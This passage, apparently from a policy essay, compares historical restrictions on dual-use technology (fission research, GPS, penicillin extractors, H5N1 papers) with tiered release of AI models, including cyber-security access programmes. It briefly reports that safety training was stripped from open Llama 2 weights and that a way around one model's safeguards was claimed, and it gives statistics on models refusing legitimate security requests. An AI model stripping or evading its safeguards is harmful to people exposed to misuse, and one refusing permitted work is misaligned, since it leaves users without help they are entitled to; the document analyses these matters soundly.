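Other attempts to withhold fission research were less effective. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, held back a letter about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium. Within weeks *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested. That July the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor might produce a new explosive element. The silence itself was also a clue for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed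 in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

### The unilateralist's curse

Szilard needed every laboratory to cooperate, because any one of them, such as Joliot's, could publish without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which several people can each release something and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates whether release would do more good than harm. Some estimates will be too optimistic, and because any one person can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether release happens.

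Suppose release would be harmful, and each of *N* people has a chance *p* of mistakenly thinking it would be beneficial. If they judge independently and act on their own judgement, then:

**chance that somebody releases it = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

With a 5% chance of error for each person, the risk grows quickly:

| People able to release it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
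| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The people involved can share their evidence or vote. If five people with a 5% error rate follow the majority, the chance of a harmful release falls from 23% to about 0.1%. People who cannot consult one another can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the true value of a release and the errors in people's estimates both typically vary by about one unit. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. The forum post *Rational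 Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse arises only when people ignore what others' restraint implies.

The errors are rarely independent. People who read the same papers and share the same fears tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of 20 may behave more like a group of five. Voting also helps less when most voters are wrong in the same way.

A rule that gives everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one person can block a beneficial disclosure. The Amsterdam surgeons who bought the van Roonhuyse secret could teach it only if they all agreed. If each of five people had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of them blocked the disclosure.

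Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, relies on this concession. In reply to their own objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the pressure to conform used to be much stronger, so the curse may have helped to offset it.

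The formula can't settle this disagreement because it gives the chance of releasing something harmful, but not how many disputed releases are harmful. If most are beneficial, letting a cautious majority stop them could cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Restricted Data and medical isotopes

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced the physicists' voluntary silence with a law. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate energy. This information was classified automatically, without an official having to review each item. A guide to classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes it as "born classified". A private scientist's new idea about bombs could therefore be secret as soon as he had it.

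The basic science of fission was already public. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes seminars that young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania gave on plutonium, reactors and bomb detonation. None of them was an expert, and they prepared by reading the many papers on fission published before the war.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, prepared to publish an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together without access to secret documents. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped its case after a newspaper printed similar information. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of the unilateralist's curse, since the magazine chose to publish when every government that knew the mechanism had chosen to keep it secret. Secrecy law may also be hard to enforce in court. Mark and Scher explain that American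 courts presume such bans on publication unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium were much easier to control than ideas, because producing them took enormous plants. A reactor that makes plutonium also makes radioactive isotopes that doctors can use to diagnose and treat disease, and these isotopes are useless for a nuclear explosion. The American government could therefore share the isotopes while keeping the reactors and the plutonium.

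In August 1946 the reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, supplied radioactive carbon to a cancer hospital in St Louis. Other hospitals and universities could apply if they had suitable staff and equipment. Exports began about a year later, over the objections of Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, who feared they would help foreign military research. By the mid-1950s Oak Ridge had made tens of thousands of shipments. Hospitals could treat an overactive thyroid with radioactive iodine without knowing how to make a bomb, so secrecy about weapons did these patients little harm.

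### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy peacefully. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, the United States gave dozens of countries training, fuel and help with research reactors in return for a promise not to use them for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later inspected many of these facilities.

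Reactors are harder to separate from weapons than isotopes are, because some of the uranium in their fuel turns into plutonium as they run. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civil aid were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that the aid gave them trained people and equipment, which made a bomb look cheaper and easier to build.

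Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought civil aid as a first step or as cover, which would produce the same pattern even if the aid had no effect. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this, but governments hide their intentions. The type of aid also matters. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons after receiving sensitive help, such as help with plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

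Nicholas Miller replies in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civil programmes also make weapons less likely in some ways. These programmes attract scrutiny from inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. A country that depends on imported fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions. Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons.

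These findings are compatible because Miller studied power programmes, while Fuhrmann studied many kinds of agreements, including those covering training and research reactors. Together they suggest that civil aid made weapons technically easier to build, but that inspections and the threat of losing supplies discouraged some countries from building them.

### Satellite navigation

The United States tried to share its Global Positioning System (GPS) while keeping the most accurate version for its armed forces. A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The designers gave the military a precise, coded signal and civilians a simpler one.

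On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the Reagan administration promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. GPS already had a civilian signal, although people often credit this promise with opening the system to civilians. The system had too few satellites for continuous worldwide use until the 1990s.

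Tests had shown that the civilian signal was more accurate than planners intended, and they worried that an enemy could use it to guide weapons. From 1990 the military deliberately added errors to the signal, so civilian receivers were usually accurate only to within about 100 metres. That would still have been more than enough to keep the Korean airliner on course, but it was less useful for landing in fog or finding an injured person on a mountain.

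Engineers soon found a way round the errors. They put a receiver at a location they knew exactly. If it gave a position 60 metres too far east, they broadcast that error, and other receivers nearby corrected for it. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations, so one part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part had added. The policy also hindered American soldiers. During the 1991 Gulf War the military had too few of its own receivers, so it bought civilian ones and temporarily switched the errors off.

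President Clinton permanently ended the deliberate GPS errors in May 2000, which made civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate. By then the military could block the signal in a particular area instead of degrading it everywhere. Russia also had its own navigation satellites, and Europe was planning some. Nobody seems to have counted the deaths that ten years of degraded signals caused or prevented.

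### Penicillin plants in Eastern Europe

Western governments restricted penicillin technology in the late 1940s partly because they feared it could help the Soviet Union make biological weapons. In 1946 the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) had offered penicillin plants to Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Ukraine, Belarus and Italy. According to *A 'Lasting Memorial' to the UNRRA?*, the plants were meant to help fight sexually transmitted diseases, which were widespread in Europe after the war.

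The restrictions centred on the Podbielniak extractor, an American machine that separated penicillin from the liquid it was made in faster and more cleanly than older equipment. Cozzoli (2025), in *Liaisons dangereuses*, describes how the British company Glaxo was about to sell the Soviet Union a complete penicillin factory in May 1948, including an extractor, an instruction book and three weeks' training. The British government persuaded Glaxo to withdraw. In January 1949 the United States embargoed the sale of extractors to the Soviet bloc.

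Experts disagreed about the military risk. One British adviser thought the Glaxo plant would be hard to convert to growing germs and would not greatly help a weapons programme. According to Capocci (2014), in *Cold Drugs*, government weapons scientists later said the extractors would be directly useful for making one particular agent. A British supply official wrote that the extractors had no inherent strategic importance, but were easy to identify, so Britain could use them to control the transfer of the latest manufacturing techniques.

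Controls on machines were stricter than controls on know-how. In the summer of 1948 Ernst Chain, a biochemist from the Oxford penicillin team, sent the Soviets a 100-page report on how to build and run a penicillin plant. The American government later refused him a visa.

The embargo probably delayed production, but by less than the dates suggest. According to Lotysz's *The embargo that built an industry*, the plants should have been running by the end of 1946, but deliveries were already late well before the formal embargo. Lotysz's *Think before You Ban* reports that Poland's first plant was ready in summer 1949, and Czechoslovakia also began production that year. The embargo on extractors did not apply to Italy, but its state plant did not start until 1952 because the Italians had expanded the project into a large research centre.

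A CIA report from 1950 or later gives a different account, in which the Polish, Yugoslav and Italian plants were not working and the Czech one was probably making some penicillin. A plant that was ready in 1949 may have produced little at first. British officials had expected the Soviets to copy the extractor within a year or two, which is a reasonable guess at how much time the embargo could gain.

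None of these historians estimates how many people died because of the embargo, but some patients clearly went without penicillin. Capocci reports that Czech hospitals were still treating syphilis with arsenic compounds in 1952, because the country's penicillin was going to the Soviet Union. Soviet production didn't meet demand until the end of the 1950s. The embargo can't explain the whole shortage, since the Soviet drug industry was also inefficient.

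During the Korean War, Western governments also restricted the finished drugs. The price of penicillin in Hong Kong rose by roughly 390% in about a month from early December 1950, according to the CIA's *Medical Intelligence Abstracts of Unevaluated Information*. American antibiotic exports to the Soviet bloc, including China, fell from $12.4 million in 1950 to $4,000 in 1952. Other Western countries largely made up the difference, selling $13 million worth in 1953. The controls contributed to a shortage in Italy, an American ally.

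The dispute damaged WHO too. In April 1950 its antibiotics committee, led by Chain, called the extractors essential for producing penicillin economically and asked WHO to help countries get them. Britain told its delegates to base their opposition on patents instead of weapons. Poland and several other countries left WHO that year in protest. Lotysz argues that the embargo eventually backfired, because Poland developed its own industry and competed with Western companies.

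### The H5N1 papers

A dispute in 2011 was about whether journals should publish two scientific papers, whereas the penicillin embargo concerned machines. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

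In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of full publication said health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents doubted that monitoring was good enough to make use of the details, and feared an accident or a deliberate release. In January 2012 flu researchers began a pause in this kind of work that ended up lasting a year.

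The board's compromise depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. The list would have been long, and any recipient could have leaked the details. Fouchier had also presented some of the findings at a conference. A WHO meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared in full within months, although the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

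No known attack has used the papers, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because a rare disaster might not happen for decades. Delaying publication for several months probably caused few deaths. The delay gave governments time to write rules for reviewing such work, though the rules would have been more useful before the experiments began.

### When publication helps defenders

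Dangerous information can help people prevent harm as well as cause it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publishing it helps defenders more than attackers.

Attackers gain little from publication if they already know the information, could discover it themselves or lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are those who can apply a discovery but could not have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone". Releasing a finished tool instead of a scientific paper extends the zone to less skilled people.

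Defenders gain from publication if the information is new to them, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can spread cheaply. Suppose ten attackers know of a weakness and half of them exploit it successfully. Publication doubles the number of attackers to 20. If it also produces a fix that cuts their success rate to 10%, the number of successful attacks falls from five to two. If no fix is possible, half of the 20 attackers succeed and the number rises to ten.

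Software flaws often fit the first case, because a company can write a fix in weeks and send it to every user over the internet. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete solution was to stop using master keys, which would have required owners all over the world to change their locks by hand. Publishing methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s would have been even worse, because knowing how to make a nuclear bomb does almost nothing to help people protect themselves from one.

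Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and it is hard to stop people from trusting familiar voices. Their framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as medical ones, so a discovery that helps attackers more than defenders could still save lives overall.

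They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow. A physicist in 1939 could have reasoned that Joliot would publish anyway, but if everyone had reasoned that way, someone would have published the graphite result too. The excuse is stronger when the other publisher is outside the field's influence, as a hostile government's scientists usually are.

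### Where restriction worked

| What the controller restricted | Other sources | Beneficial uses still possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Few, and very expensive to create | Medical isotopes, inspected reactors | Nuclear weapons spread slowly |
| Fission research in 1939–40 | Physicists in several countries | Few uses existed yet | Some results stayed secret after a late start |
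| Accurate civilian GPS | Correction stations, Russian satellites | Navigation to within about 100 metres | Restriction lost most of its value within ten years |
| Penicillin extractors | Older machines, local copies | Less efficient penicillin production | Some plants opened anyway |
| Details of the H5N1 experiments | Two research teams, a conference audience | General warnings about the risk | Journals published both papers in full |

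Restriction worked best on the materials for nuclear weapons, which are scarce and can't be copied the way a document can. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Export controls are only part of the reason, because many countries signed a treaty against acquiring nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's for protection.

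Having few suppliers made controls on nuclear technology easier to enforce. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the main exporters agreed on common rules for what they would sell. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan showed how much harm one rival supplier could do. He took enrichment designs from a company in the Netherlands, used them in Pakistan's weapons programme, and later sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

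Restriction harmed patients least when the countries controlling a technology could supply its safe product separately. Hospitals received isotopes without reactors, and for a time Western countries sold Eastern Europe finished penicillin while withholding the extractors used to make it. But the Korean War controls covered the drug too. Officials wanted to deny it to enemy armies, although civilians also needed it.

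A restriction may also send buyers to suppliers who are harder to supervise. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this is happening with AI, citing DeepSeek R1, a capable open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American controls on chip exports. The controls did not prevent a rival source from emerging, but they may have delayed it.

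## How AI capabilities are released, and who gets them

Anyone can download DeepSeek R1, but only vetted users can run Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic. Most AI releases fall between the two. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, credit earlier researchers with moving beyond a simple choice between open and closed release. Irene Solaiman described a gradient that runs from fully closed models, through staged release and hosted access, to downloadable and fully open models. Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use a model through an interface that lets the developer set rules, watch for misuse and cut users off.

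| Form of release | What users receive | What they can inspect | What they can modify | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, except results the developer shares | Nothing, unless invited to test it | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Tiered access | Answers, with fewer limits for vetted users | Answers | Only what the developer allows | Yes | Yes, for one user or everyone |
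| Public hosted access | Answers, with standard safeguards | Answers | Only what the developer allows | Yes | Yes, for one user or everyone |
| Open weights | The trained model | Its internal workings | Everything, including safeguards | No | No |
| Open weights with data and code | The trained model and the means of making it | How the developer trained it, too | Everything, including the training | No | No |

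A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can store what users type, run filters that block some requests, and close accounts.

None of this works once someone has a copy of the weights. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's customisation service, but a developer can detect and stop this.

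Sending weights only to approved people is risky for the same reason. Meta announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), somebody leaked them to the public on 3 March.

People who have a model's weights still need enough hardware to run it. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding them in memory takes nine AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people therefore use large open-weight models through a hosting company, but they can choose the company, and no single company can cut them all off.

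Open weights also don't show how to make another model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, says people must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) notes that many companies meet only part of this definition, a practice critics call "open washing". The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models. Repeating the training still takes a lot of computing power and skilled staff.

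### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In early 2026 Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 7 April it announced that it would not release the model to the public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

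One of the first flaws the model found was a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used program for playing video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Anthropic withheld details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of these it published a hash, or digital fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing the details to attackers now.

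People without access still benefited when a partner fixed software they used. But an excluded company could not use the model to check its private code. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) bases admission on whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had already found over 10,000 serious flaws, and were finding them faster than they could be checked and fixed. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and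 individuals would eventually need such tools.

A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, so vetted users get the same model as the public but with weaker safeguards.

Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

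| Level | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of the work, secure accounts | Two days |
| Red Team Access, for testing systems by attacking them | Organisations | Evidence of established testing work, background checks on staff | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government | None |

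Independent researchers can get only the first level. A small testing firm with none of the usual industry credentials can apply for the second, but it must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### The June directive

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every customer's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

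The two sides disagreed about the danger. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence against its account.

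Officials let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 first. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government attached conditions, which Anthropic accepted. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

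A White House order of 2 June had already asked companies to let the government see their most capable models before anyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, objects that the threshold for this preview is classified, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers. The European Union can also demand access to models, but a published law sets out its powers.

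### OpenAI's security models

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes some safeguards for people who verify their identity and say they do defensive work. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only users at the programme's highest level got the new model, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it could not see, for example because they did not let it store their data.

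OpenAI writes that it does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective checks that it can automate. But it has reserved its most permissive models for smaller groups, at least at first. In May, it offered one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure.

By August, approved individuals could also apply for the top level, which OpenAI had renamed Daybreak Red. It includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to find new flaws and write working attacks. Since September, individual members have had to protect their accounts with a physical security key, because a stolen account would give an attacker the same access.

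### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. The companies are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

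Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two attacks its researchers had discovered with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither attack affected any system in use, so publication gave attackers little to exploit.

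Defenders can respond to the December findings without knowing the details, because newer encryption standards without these weaknesses already exist. Both companies brought forward their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the secrecy keeps independent cryptographers from checking how serious the problem is or whether the old methods could be repaired.

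### AlphaFold and later biology tools

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, a model from the London company DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind demonstrated the model's accuracy in late 2020 but did not publish the full method and code until July 2021. By then, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had built a similar tool using the few details DeepMind had disclosed.

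That July, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute also opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted protein shapes, which grew to more than 200 million within about a year. Because the developers gave away the predictions as well as the instructions for making them, biologists could look up a protein without running the model or knowing anything about AI.

Other scientists quickly improved on the software. DeepMind had designed it for single proteins, but within days of its release the bioinformatician Yoshitaka Moriwaki showed that it could also predict how two proteins fit together if the user joined their sequences with a stretch of filler. Another group built ColabFold, a much faster version that runs through a web browser.

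By late 2025, AlphaFold had more than three million users in over 190 countries, according to Google DeepMind. That figure doesn't show how much difference the tool made. A study by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, but some of that difference may be because the laboratories that adopted it would have been more productive anyway. Nobody has yet shown how many patients have benefited.

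Google DeepMind placed tighter restrictions on AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins bind to drugs. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, and could make only about ten predictions a day. They could not test drug molecules of their choice. The company's sister firm, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to develop drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter complaining that they could not check or build on the work. That November, the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights, still for non-commercial use only.

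The restriction did not stop others from building similar models. The start-up Chai Discovery released one in September 2024, and researchers at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could also use and modify for free. The AlphaFold 3 paper had described the method in detail, which must have helped. In February 2026, Isomorphic reported that a new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a set of difficult cases, but it did not publish the method and kept the system for itself and its partners.

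The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, openly released the weights, code and data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses.

OpenAI chose tiered access for GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that it announced on 16 April 2026. At first only business customers in the United States could apply, and early users included Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three requirements for organisations: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and access limited to approved staff in a secure system. These requirements and the business contract together excluded independent scientists and many university laboratories.

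OpenAI later opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. It offered a managed workspace to those without a business account, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the model has two levels of access, and the newest version is available only at the higher one. A separate plan for academic laboratories covers only American universities and doesn't let them connect the model to their own software. A biologist in Kenya can look up any protein in AlphaFold's database, but can use GPT-Rosalind only through an approved employer.

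### Researchers whom safeguards refuse or delay

Safeguards block some legitimate work because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who requests a working attack on a published flaw to test a repair. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses, while the version for verified defenders writes the attack.

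OpenAI has also measured how often its models carry out advanced security requests, such as writing an attack that combines several flaws (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, top level | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, top level | 95.0% |

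The second row shows that approval at the lower level made almost no difference to how often these requests were refused. Even at the top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused more than two-fifths of them, and security researchers complained. But OpenAI chose the riskiest kind of request, so the figures do not mean that the public model refuses 98.5% of legitimate security work.

Safeguards seem to reduce performance much less on ordinary scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model completed 75.3% of a set of scientific research tasks, against 74.6% for Fable 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. That average could hide a large effect on a few fields, such as research on dangerous viruses.

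A filter can be quite accurate and still block mostly legitimate requests. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 2% of the rest. It will stop nine malicious requests and about 200 legitimate ones. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that anyone reviewing a release should separately measure how much misuse the safeguards deter and how much they hinder legitimate work.

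Delay is harder to measure. Anthropic says high demand has pushed its reviews for Red Team Access past the two-week target, but doesn't say by how much. One security company told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed in weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish this account, and the improvement could come from better skills as well as fewer refusals. Neither company appears to have published how many qualified applicants it turned down, or what those people would have done with access.

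### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual measure of the gap between closed and open-weight models is time. If the best closed model reaches a score of 60 in January and an open-weight model reaches 60 in May, the lag is four months, even if the best closed model has reached 75 by then.

The research group Epoch AI did this in October 2025 with a scale that combines results from many tests, and found an average lag of about three months. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used outside data to estimate a lag of roughly four to eight months. Both estimates are for general ability and predate Mythos. The lag in hacking may be different. If a lag of four to eight months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and December 2026.

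Evidence from 2026 points to a small gap, but much of it is weak. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours open models, says that the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models in June, but it doesn't name the test. It also says that two security companies used older open-weight models to get results comparable to those of Mythos. However, one of them, Aisle, had given its models the sections of code that contained the flaws, and finding a flaw there is much easier than searching a whole operating system for it.

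RUSI's commentary reports that some open-weight models were approaching the best closed ones on hacking tests by mid-2026, but that closed models were still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

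## Whether the historical evidence applies to powerful AI

If other developers can match a restricted AI model within a year, withholding it delays both its benefits and its misuse by a year at most. Some people think even that is too long. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths a form of murder. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, was objecting to slower AI development, but the history of forceps and seat belts suggests a similar argument for releasing models that already exist:

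1. Withholding life-saving technologies has cost lives.
2. Powerful AI can save lives.
3. So withholding powerful AI will cost lives.
4. So developers should release it openly.

### Testing the argument

History only partly supports the claim that withholding a life-saving technology causes deaths. The Chamberlens' secrecy probably led to some babies' deaths, and Bayer's refusal to license Nexavar left most eligible Indian patients without it. But long patents seem to have brought new drugs to many countries sooner, and millions of Americans didn't wear the seat belts already in their cars. Withholding a technology causes deaths when people have the skill, money and willingness to use it and lack only the instructions or the permission.

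A developer can keep the weights of a life-saving AI model private and still let people use the model. A hospital with hosted access misses out only on what it could have done with the weights, such as adapting the model or running it without sending patients' records to another company. The harm from withholding the weights is therefore the number of lives that releasing them would save beyond those that hosted access saves. The harm is greater if the developer lets no one else use the model.

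The weakest step is the last one, because it leaves out misuse. That doesn't matter for seat belts, which nobody can use to kill large numbers of people. For a dual-use technology, release must prevent more deaths than it causes. Even then, the argument compares open release only with withholding, and some choice in between might save more people than either.

### Rentosertib and the length of clinical trials

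Wider access to AI may do little to speed up a new drug, because testing takes much longer than design. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, took about 18 months to choose the target protein and design the molecule with AI, and was testing the drug in people by early 2022.

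Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would bring human testing to about eight years. If a better model had cut the design work from 18 months to six, patients would get the drug one year sooner, but testing would still take eight years. Companies can't safely skip the trials. An earlier trial had encouraging results, but it gave the drug or a placebo to only 71 patients for 12 weeks. That is too few patients and too short a time to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

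AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better models cut that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many successful drugs. But those drugs would still take years to reach patients, so a six-month delay in releasing a model would be a small part of the wait. Delay matters more for uses that need no trial, such as fixing a hospital's software.

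### How AI differs from earlier technologies

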